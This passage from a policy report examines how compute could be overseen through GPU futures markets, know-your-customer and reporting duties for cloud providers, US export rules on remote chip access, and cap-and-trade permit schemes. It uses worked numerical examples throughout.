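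This matters because CME's contracts would settle against on-demand prices, which come from a smaller part of the market. If an index averages 50,000 GPU-hours of rentals a day at $2.50, a trader who holds 10,000 futures could raise the average to $2.70 by renting 10,000 of those hours at $3.50. The trader would overpay by $10,000 a day, or $300,000 if settlement uses the average for a whole 30-day month. The futures cover 7.3 million GPU-hours, so the 20-cent increase would earn the trader $1.46 million. Index companies can discard suspicious prices, so a real attempt would have to be subtler, but it would cost little if the index covered few rentals.

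Dominant providers could move the index even more easily. The CFTC notes that some published price series rely partly on list prices that providers set. It asks what would stop a provider from changing its list price, moving capacity on or off a marketplace, or refusing to trade while the index company was collecting prices. A provider that had sold futures would profit from a lower index, and a temporary cut in its on-demand price would cost it little if it earned most of its revenue from private contracts.

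The CFTC also doubts that compute is fungible enough yet, meaning that a buyer would accept one unit in place of another. Prices for the same chip differ by provider, region and type of contract. Traders also can't store GPU-hours. With oil, they can buy now and store it when oil for later delivery is expensive, which keeps present and future prices in line. The CFTC doesn't treat this as ruling out compute futures, and cites electricity, which is also hard to store, as a precedent.

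The CFTC asked whether a contract should settle against a price computed from data that it may be unable to "observe, verify, or surveil". This question is especially awkward for the exchanges because, whichever prices they use, they have to answer one of the CFTC's two main objections. On-demand prices are fairly visible but come from a thin part of the market. Private contracts represent the market better, but an index built from them relies on documents that outsiders can't see.

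### The responses and the delay

*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026). Some of the disagreement was between supporters of compute futures. Andrawes Bahou, Compute Desk's chief executive, warned that indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals would very probably be manipulated, because those markets have so few transactions that a small amount of money can move prices. He was criticising a rival's product, but the arithmetic above suggests that his concern was reasonable. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz instead stressed the risk of having no US futures market, arguing that trading might scatter across smaller platforms or move offshore. Both comments appear in 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

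The same report quotes Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, who considers compute futures useful in principle but worries about how companies build the indexes. He says that in a market with little trading, related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand. In the example above, the trader's $300,000 would then go to an affiliate, so the manipulation would cost almost nothing.

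At the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee in August, industry figures had already pushed for compute derivatives and warned against over-regulation, as Lothian (2026) reported in *CFTC's New AI Playbook*. Terry Duffy, chief executive of CME, complained about the long review of its contract when the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*.

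The complaints didn't speed up the review. CME had planned to start trading on 5 October, but on 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, saying the contracts raised novel or complex issues, as 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) reported. On 4 November, at the CFTC's request, CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on the condition that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. Traders tend to gather where others already trade, so CME had good reason to fear that a rival would open first. The NYMEX contracts therefore can't start before early 2027, and the CFTC plans more meetings with index companies before it decides.

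Trading has already begun in the European Union. On 3 December, Compute Desk announced that futures on its H100, H200, B200 and B300 indexes were available on a trading venue there, supervised by Cyprus's securities regulator. Only professional traders admitted as members can use the venue. The CFTC therefore can't keep compute futures from existing by waiting, though one small venue doesn't prove that Andreessen Horowitz is right about trading moving offshore.

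### What a position reveals

Futures supervisors collect a lot of information, mostly about traders. Brokers have to identify their customers. In the US, brokers and clearing firms report large positions to the CFTC daily, with the names of those who own or control the accounts. An exchange also has to file the terms of each contract. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, those terms include position limits, position-reporting requirements and the composition and calculation of any index used for cash settlement.

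This looks like it could be very useful for AI oversight. As calculated earlier, a 90-day training run at the lapsed US threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s. A developer that hedged all of them would buy about 32,000 contracts for each of three months, and the CFTC would see a position of about 96,000 contracts under the developer's name, possibly a year or two before the run began.

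But the CFTC couldn't tell whether the developer was planning training or inference, because rising rents make both more expensive. It also couldn't tell whether the developer would rent any chips, since the developer might abandon its plans and sell the contracts, or might just be betting on the price. A bank or hedge fund with no interest in AI models could hold the same position. Because the contracts settle in cash, those outstanding could cover more H100s than exist.

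Some developers would also not appear in the futures records. A company that owns its chips, as Google and Meta do, has no rent to hedge, and one that has signed a five-year lease at a fixed price has already removed the risk that futures protect against. These are the developers most likely to do very large training runs. Others might hedge through a private derivative with a bank, which would then buy the futures in its own name. The CFTC also collects reports of such derivatives, so it could often identify the customer, but it would still learn only who had hedged against price changes.

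Setting position limits might reveal more. These limits cap the number of contracts a trader may hold, so that nobody can dominate the market. To help set them, the CFTC asked how to estimate the deliverable supply of compute, meaning the amount that sellers could provide. A sound estimate would require someone to count rentable chips, and that count would be useful to governments whether or not the futures succeeded.

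Exchanges often let hedgers exceed a position limit if they show a real commercial need. A developer that wanted to hedge 32,000 chips might therefore have to tell the exchange how many it expected to rent and when. This is the only way a futures position could alert a supervisor to a planned purchase of compute. It requires a limit lower than the hedge the developer wants, and a developer that would rather disclose its plans than hedge less. Even then, the exchange would need to know only that the developer planned to rent the chips, not what it would use them for.

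### Could the CFTC see the rental market itself?

Information-sharing arrangements give supporters of oversight a better argument than position data does. The CFTC asked whether an exchange should have to maintain such an arrangement with every compute marketplace and provider whose transactions or list prices enter a settlement index. If it required this, a US financial regulator could gain regular access to records of ordinary compute rentals, apparently for the first time.

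Those records would have to be detailed. To catch the manipulation that Piskorski describes, an investigator needs to know who rented the chips, who supplied them and whether the two companies have a common owner. To judge whether a price was out of line, the investigator also needs the chip type, quantity, location, dates and price. These details cover six of the seven fields in an allocation record, all except the stated purpose. A futures supervisor would want them for reasons unrelated to AI safety, which could make the requirement easier to pass than a law written to monitor developers. Once the CFTC had the data, it could share them with other federal agencies that asked, although US law restricts what it can publish about individual companies' business.

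How much this would reveal about training depends on the index. CME's contracts would lead to records of on-demand rentals, which hardly anyone uses to train a frontier model. Compute Desk says it uses verified private transactions for bulk, reserved capacity. An index built on those transactions suits large developers' hedges best, and its records would be much closer to what an overseer wants. For now, the futures on Compute Desk's indexes trade under a regulator in Cyprus. The company says its indexes comply with the EU's benchmark rules, which require index providers to keep records of the data behind their prices, so an official with the right powers would have those records to inspect.

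Unless the law compelled providers to give prices to index companies, those that disliked sharing their customers' names could also avoid the requirement by ceasing to do so. The CFTC seems aware of the problem, since it asked whether futures would change providers' incentives to publish prices or disclose how much of their capacity they had committed. If many providers withdrew, the index would rest on fewer transactions and become easier to manipulate, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Providers that publish list prices would find it harder to withdraw, because index companies can read those prices on the providers' websites. But a list price involves no customer, so the CFTC couldn't learn who was renting from an arrangement that covered only list prices.

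In its request, the CFTC also asked whether compute markets present greater money-laundering and know-your-customer (KYC) concerns than older commodity markets, and what difficulties brokers would have with compute futures. KYC rules require a seller to establish a customer's real identity and keep a record of it. Under them, a futures broker must identify the person who trades the contract. But a developer could rent 32,000 chips without opening a futures account, and then only a KYC duty on the compute provider would establish the developer's identity.

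## The case for making compute sellers identify customers and report large training runs

US compute providers have no general duty to identify their customers. When the Commerce Department asked about this in 2021, respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency.

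Some researchers and officials want compute providers to check each large customer's identity, keep a record of it, and tell the government when a customer trains a very large model. Developers could still buy compute by auction or private contract.

### Why the seller

Without the sellers' help, governments mostly depend on developers to report their own training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that such reports may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. A seller's records give officials a second account of the same run, from a company with different interests. A developer that wanted to hide the run would have to deceive the seller or persuade it to lie too.

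Providers also already have most of the information they would need to report, because they can estimate a customer's total computation from billing records without looking at the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim (2023) base their proposal on this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They expected the scheme to affect only a few customers of a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could easily afford the staff to run it. There are more large sellers now, including CoreWeave, but still not many.

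A provider can also act on what it learns by cutting off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip or control its use once it has been shipped abroad. Egan and Heim therefore preferred allowing Chinese customers monitored access over banning them completely, which they thought would push those customers towards Chinese suppliers and leave the US knowing less.

Governments already require private companies in other industries to check who their customers are. Airlines have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks have to know whose money they are moving.

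### A scheme borrowed from banking

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing predate concern about frontier AI. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, because hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. In 2023 Microsoft called for a KYC programme for AI, and Egan and Heim worked out a detailed version that year, modelled on US banking rules.

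Their scheme starts with a threshold, measured in total operations. They suggested setting it at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and reviewing it regularly. More efficient algorithms might justify lowering it, and better defences against misuse might justify raising it.

The provider would have to keep a running total of each customer's compute, since a customer can cross the threshold through several smaller purchases. If a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days at a time, no single contract comes near 10^26 FLOP, but the fourth takes the total past it. Egan and Heim want the provider to begin its checks before the customer crosses the threshold.

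A customer above the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identity of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries. It would also ask roughly what the compute was for and whether the customer was subletting any of it, and watch for use that didn't match the answers. Egan and Heim concede that providers would find the stated purpose hard to verify, partly because training and inference can both use many chips.

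Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, for example because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more compute than today's leading models need. The original scheme therefore protects ordinary buyers more than the US proposal that followed it.

The banking model also shows how customers might evade the scheme. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. To avoid these reports, people began splitting their deposits, a practice known as structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime. A developer could do the same by renting about 3,200 H100s for 90 days from each of ten providers. Together they would supply 10^26 FLOP, but each provider would see only a tenth of it. Egan and Heim propose letting providers share information about customers. Because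 this may break antitrust law when the providers are competitors, they want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim, Egan and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024 by giving compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft and its data centres from attack. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much compute. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work, such as whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws compute when a customer breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter that the law has to require.

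Record keeping is easier for providers than verification because it mostly means keeping data they collect anyway. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably estimate how much compute a job used and what kind of job it was. But they say providers cannot today check the training data, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's data and code.

Compute providers can enforce rules by cutting off customers, which is technically easy but loses them revenue. Enforcement also requires someone to decide that a customer has broken a rule. A provider can easily refuse a developer that lacks a required licence, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous.

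### A reportable sale under the 2024 proposal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models. In January 2024, the department published a proposed rule that combined these reports with the identity checks from the 2021 order. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

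Suppose a French developer asks a US provider for 40,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rule would require nothing more, so an American developer could train a model of any size without a report. The French developer would have to give its name, address, country of incorporation, owners, source of payment and contact details, and the provider would also log the IP addresses it used to access the account.

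The provider would then verify the information, using documents or other means. It would have to write its own procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it couldn't form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

A provider would have to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could have to report without being certain. A sale could also become reportable after it was agreed. In one of the department's examples, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client and learns only after training has begun that the model will meet the technical conditions.

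The proposal left the model size threshold to later guidance. Executive Order 14110 contained a provisional test that required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or 50,000 at their 8-bit peak. The French developer's 40,000 chips would therefore have met the first condition but not the second. A long run on a medium-sized cluster could have escaped the test, which is a good reason to count only total operations.

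If the department had done that, the provider would have had 15 days from the sale, or from learning that it was reportable, to send in the customer's details and the following facts about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the model of AI chip
- how the customer protected its trained model from theft, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.

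Much of the information in the report doesn't appear in a billing record, so the provider would have had to ask the customer for it. Unlike an ordinary invoice, the report would have shown that a training run was planned, and it would have arrived before the run started if the parties signed early enough. It had no field for the price or the finished model's intended use. The department could have asked for more information afterwards, and the provider would have had another 15 days to answer.

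Foreign resellers would also have had to check their customers' identities. If the French developer had rented the same American chips through a reseller in Dubai, the reseller would have reported to the US provider within 15 days, and the provider would have passed the report to the department within 30 days of the sale. If a provider learned that a reseller had failed to fix faulty identity checks, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Each year the provider would also have sent the department a list of its foreign resellers.

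### What happened to the proposal

The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Two months later, AGORA listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, and it seems never to have taken effect.

The revocation affected the two halves of the rule differently. The identity checks on providers' own foreign customers rest on the 2021 order, which a later presidential document on govinfo, the government's publication site, lists without mentioning any revocation. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still require these checks. The training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers, which would have told the government about large training runs, rested on the revoked order.

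The department returned to the subject through export controls. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a company that wants to export H200s to China under a January 2026 rule must describe how the recipient screens its customers and list intended remote users in certain countries. A much broader rule followed in November 2026 and led Asian data centres to look for American tenants.

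### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but many rented them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts these rentals by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre outside the US that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by these companies' subsidiaries.

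The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's rated speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. At the effective rate used earlier, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than the 2023 order did. The threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer has the chips. A Chinese company with 800 H100s for a week is above it, while one with 700 for a year is below it, even though the second could do about 45 times as much computation.

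Chip exporters must now obtain information about a data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether any of its tenants have Chinese owners. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that keeps poor records may therefore struggle to buy chips, which is probably a stronger incentive to keep good records than an occasional inspection.

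The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts selling more than the permitted capacity to Chinese companies, it needs a licence even though the hardware hasn't moved. Data centres that already do so must hold a licence, not just have applied for one, by 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The firm says the rule can also apply when a permitted customer uses the compute to train models for a Chinese company, or just provides models to one. To comply, an operator may need to ask what its customers are doing and for whom.

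A foreign provider that uses Nvidia chips now faces the same questions. This answers an objection that respondents raised to the 2021 order, that foreign customers would leave US providers for foreign ones. But the new rule has a large domestic gap. National Law Review notes that its terms don't cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States, because those chips haven't been exported.

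Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. A court might accept that the Bureau can attach conditions to a chip's use but reject its authority over the rental itself.

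### Who has to report today

Most current reporting laws apply to developers and not to the companies that sell them compute.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Threshold | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Developer | Give notice of the model within two weeks | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | European Commission |
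| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | More than 10^26 operations in training; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services; the public |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish a safety framework | More than 10^26 operations in training and annual revenue above $500 million | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public |
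| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer | Undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, besides duties similar to California's | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors; the state |
| US remote-access rule (since 19 November 2026) | Chip exporter or foreign data-centre operator | Obtain a licence; keep evidence of customer checks | More than 12 million units of processing performance for companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries | Bureau of Industry and Security |

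The EU law imposes its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. So Amazon has no duty to notify the Commission merely because somebody trains a model on its chips.

Of the four laws on developers, the EU's comes closest to requiring developers to report a training run. The two-week reporting period begins when the model passes the threshold or when the developer knows that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends because they have to allocate compute for a large run in advance. A contract for 3,200 H100s over 90 days, which is about 10^25 FLOP, would be good evidence of when a developer knew, but the Act doesn't oblige the seller to hand it over.

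California and New York use training compute mainly to decide which developers their laws cover. Neither state requires a report when a large run begins. California came close to regulating sellers in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a model it covered, ask about the customer's business purpose, and be able to shut down the customer's work. These duties would have applied to both American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed the following year, does not include them.

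As a result, a provider in Texas could rent 32,000 H100s to an American developer for 90 days, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP, and none of these laws would require the provider to tell anyone. Heim and colleagues identified the same weakness in the 2023 order, which covered only foreign customers, and proposed extending the records to domestic ones. An American company can train a dangerous model too, so a scheme meant to warn of dangerous models has little reason to cover only foreign customers, though there is more reason to do so if the aim is to stop hackers or the Chinese army.

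### Auction houses, brokers and anonymous bids

The 2024 proposal had no category for brokers or auction houses, so their duties would have depended on their contracts. A broker that only introduced a buyer to a data centre would have had no account with the buyer, so the data centre would have done the identity checks. A US company that rented other firms' chips and sublet them in its own name would have counted as a provider, although it could have agreed to use the original provider's identification programme. A venture-capital firm that sublet a cluster to its startups would apparently have counted as a provider too. An auction house may or may not have counted as one, depending on whether it sold the compute or only ran the bidding.

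The proposal would have allowed anonymous bids as long as the provider identified each foreign customer before opening their account. Fluence's practice of hiding both sides' names until the deal stage would probably have been acceptable.

Checking identities after the auction could make the price wrong, though. In Mithril's example, the winners of the three machines each pay $13, the highest losing bid. If one of them then fails its identity check, the $13 bidder should have won and the price should have been $12, the next bid down. The auctioneer would have to run the auction again or charge the remaining winners too much. It would be better to check everyone first and then let them bid under numbers, to hide their identities from rivals.

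The proposal defined a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", so a literal reader might conclude that a foreign developer's losing bid for a huge cluster was reportable. The department probably didn't intend this, since its deadlines ran from when a transaction occurred, but an auction house would have wanted the department to clarify.

The remote-access rule leaves less room for anonymity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers both direct access and access through an intermediary. Suppose a broker bids for capacity in Malaysia on behalf of a client it refuses to name. The data centre can't rule out that the client has a Chinese owner, so it can't reassure its chip supplier, which has to treat the refusal as a warning sign. The broker could keep the name from other bidders, but the data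 centre needs to know enough about the client to satisfy its supplier. It isn't clear whether the Bureau would accept a certificate from an auction house that had done the checks itself.

A spot auction adds a counting problem, because the winners can change every few minutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add separate restricted customers together. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold if counted separately but above it if counted together. A cautious operator would have to track the total continuously or exclude restricted bidders. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider serving restricted customers from separate facilities, because the threshold applies across data centres that share work over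 a network.

A developer could bid for compute anonymously and still obey the EU and state laws, because its duties under them are the same however it bought the compute. But if nobody in the chain of sale recorded the buyer's name, officials who doubted the developer's report could not check it against a seller's record.

### Sellers with a stake in their customers

The argument for seller records depends on the seller having different interests from the developer, which is often not the case among the largest companies. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent compute to these developers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced research happens at the big cloud companies or in partnership with them.

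Any seller may hesitate to report a good customer, but one that owns shares in the customer has more to lose. At $2.35 an hour, the French developer's order would cost about $200 million. Suppose the provider would make $60 million in profit on the sale and fears that a report would lose it the contract. The 2024 proposal set a maximum civil penalty of twice the transaction's value (or $250,000, adjusted for inflation, if that was greater), which would be about $400 million here. If the provider considered only the money, the maximum penalty would deter it as long as the chance of getting caught was above 15%. Suppose the provider also owns shares in the developer, and a report would reduce their value by $200 million. Not reporting would then save it $260 million, and the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 65% for the penalty to deter it.

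The proposal partly anticipated this. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. If the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large enough model, it must report the deal, even without an ordinary sale. An investor also tends to know more than a supplier about a developer's plans, so it would find it harder to deny that it knew. And executives can't treat the penalties as a business expense, because the proposal provided for up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

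Penalties seem to make companies more likely to report. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. That was a small sum for a large bank, so banks may have responded mainly to the discovery that regulators were paying attention. Congress has since offered larger rewards to whistleblowers who report breaches of the money-laundering rules. Similar rewards for cloud companies' staff could be useful, because an engineer who sets up a 40,000-chip cluster knows it exists even if the company doesn't report it.

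Officials could also require the developer and the provider to report separately, then compare their reports. This works best when the companies are independent. Partners could agree on a false figure, but both would have to use the same figure in their invoices, accounts and answers to inspectors. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department assess providers' compliance and request audits of their identity checks, but it didn't require regular comparisons with developers' own figures.

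Comparing records is hardest when a developer owns its chips. Heim and colleagues say that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by classing its compute as internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that companies with very large clusters of their own might keep the same records as a cloud provider. Google's cloud division, for example, would then report on Google's AI researchers. Because both belong to the same company, an inspector would need evidence from outside it, such as the chip manufacturer's delivery records or the data centre's electricity use.

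## The case for capping compute and trading permits

A government that identifies buyers and collects reports learns about large training runs but doesn't limit them. Some researchers want a regulator to cap total compute and let developers trade compute permits, each of which gives the right to use a stated amount. Developers would need permits whether they rent or own their chips, so the system would also cover companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta.

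### How cap-and-trade works

Governments have mostly used cap and trade against air pollution. The regulator sets a cap on total emissions for a period and issues permits that add up to it. It can auction the permits or give them away. Companies then trade them, and at the end of the period each company surrenders enough permits to cover its measured emissions. A company that falls short pays a heavy penalty. Some schemes let companies save, or "bank", spare permits for a later period.

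Trading moves permits to the companies that gain most from them. Suppose two developers each hold permits for 10^26 FLOP and plan a run of that size. The first would pay up to $300 million to double its run, while the second expects to make $120 million from its own. If the first buys the second's permits for $200 million, both are better off, and total compute stays at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator doesn't need to know what either run is worth.

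Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe two common ways of giving permits away. Under grandfathering, a company gets a fixed fraction of what it used in the past. If the fraction is 0.9, a developer that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP last year gets permits for 1.8 × 10^26, and a newcomer gets none. Under benchmarking, a company's permits depend on its output and on an efficiency standard for producing it. Governments give permits away partly because they fear that companies would otherwise move somewhere with looser rules, a problem known as carbon leakage. Free permits still discourage use, because a company that uses a permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it.

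To enforce the cap, the regulator has to keep a registry with an account for every company, and this registry is itself an allocation record. It lists each company, the permits that company received, bought, sold and surrendered, the dates and, if traders must report them, the prices. It doesn't need to include the chip type or location. Compute permits would be in FLOP, whereas invoices count GPU-hours, which an overseer has to convert to FLOP. If the cap covered only training, every surrendered permit would also represent compute used for training, provided somebody had measured the run correctly.

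The registry could also give some warning of large training runs. A developer that plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP and holds permits for a third of that has to get the rest, and the registry would record the transfer. But the developer could wait until just before the surrender date, so a regulator that wanted notice would have to require developers to hold the permits before training began.

### Permits weighted by risk

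In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes a cap on the compute that developers use for "high-stakes" training runs. The regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which runs count as high-stakes. It would then scale the number of permits each developer needs by a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run.

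Suppose the cap is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers X and Y each plan to use 2 × 10^26. X has a multiplier of 0.8 and Y has one of 1.5.

| | Planned FLOP | Multiplier | Permits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 × 10^26 | 0.8 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Y | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Both | 4 × 10^26 | | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Y with better safeguards | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Both, after Y improves | 4 × 10^26 | | 4.0 × 10^26 |

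The two plans don't fit under the cap at first. If X gets all the permits it needs, permits for 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP remain, and at its current multiplier Y can train with only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If Y improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.2, both plans fit exactly. Suppose permits for 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, compared with about $160 million to rent the chips at the price used earlier. The lower multiplier then also saves Y $60 million, so Y has a financial reason to spend up to that much on safeguards, even if it cares nothing about safety.

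This scheme caps weighted compute, not actual compute. If Y also reached 0.8, the same permits would allow the two developers to use a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Christoph would presumably welcome that, since the extra training would come with better safeguards. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on total training compute could set the lowest multiplier at 1.

Christoph would use random audits and escalating penalties, rather than monitoring every run as it happens, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. As with unreported sales, penalties have to be higher when the chance of getting caught is lower. Auction revenue would help pay for evaluation and auditing in countries that lack them, and groups of countries could agree to accept one another's audits.

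Christoph gives no formula for the multiplier. A regulator might adapt the one in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), although that formula is meant to set safety requirements for models in use. It multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.5, would count as 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The formula sets a minimum value for reach so that a powerful model doesn't count as harmless just because its developer has isolated it.

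The formula would work poorly for permits for two reasons. First, reach depends on what customers connect the model to, which nobody knows before training. Second, autonomy is measured relative to the most autonomous system so far, so a developer's factor would fall whenever a rival released something more autonomous. The developer would then need fewer permits for a model that was no safer than before.

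### A cap on building chips

A regulator could instead require permits for making chips, which are easier to count than operations. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this as part of "Plan A", a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040. Countries would cap their production of compute and robots and auction permits, which buyers could trade freely. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

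*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the scheme to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. The scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to pay before they built anything. It would spread only the proceeds, leaving ownership of the chips as concentrated as before.

Plan A's cap is very loose by present standards. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and a US total of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. At the effective rate used earlier, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in under a minute. The permits would slow the growth of compute, but they wouldn't keep any training run small. A registry of chip permits wouldn't show whether the chips were used for training or inference.

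The cap might eventually have to cover ordinary computers too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A suggests that if consumer hardware production looked likely to roughly double, governments might need to cap consumer chips, redesign them so they couldn't train AI, or both.

Governments would also have to agree on how to divide the total. The review finds no obvious formula for robots, because a limit per person would cut China's lead and the US would object to a limit based on what each country already has. The same problem would presumably arise with chips, where the US leads.

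### Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi want permits for a different reason. They think developers use too much compute, which prices out universities and small companies and causes pollution. Their cap would therefore reward efficiency, and it would cover inference but not training.

They would give each company a free annual allowance, which they call AI Allowances:

A = O × B × C

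O is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses for inference, perhaps averaged over two years. B is the benchmark, the energy that an efficient company would use per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that runs on clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the previous year's rules or abused a monopoly.

The allowance is an amount of energy, so the number of FLOP it covers depends on the company's own energy use per FLOP, E:

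F = A / E

Suppose two companies each used 10^27 FLOP and have a C of 1. The first needs 20% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark, so its allowance covers 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. It can do the same work as before and sell a fifth of its allowance. The second needs 25% more energy per FLOP than the benchmark, so its allowance covers only 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP. It has to buy allowances, become more efficient or do less work.

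Bornstein and Bedi then calculate how much compute a company would choose to use. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss from its AI's errors of 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. It also pays a for each FLOP. Without permits it maximises

u = −1/x^k − ax

An extra FLOP reduces the loss by k/x^(k+1), so the company keeps adding compute until this equals a. That gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

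With permits, the company can sell y FLOP of its allowance at a price of b each, or buy if y is negative. It now maximises −1/x^k − ax + by, and x + y can't exceed F. Each FLOP it uses costs a and also uses up an allowance worth b, so the total cost is a + b and the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller than before whenever b is above zero. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, in arbitrary units, the company's use falls from 10 to 5. The allowance F doesn't appear in the formula for x. It determines only how much the company trades. With an allowance of 10 it sells 5, and with an allowance of 3 it buys 2.

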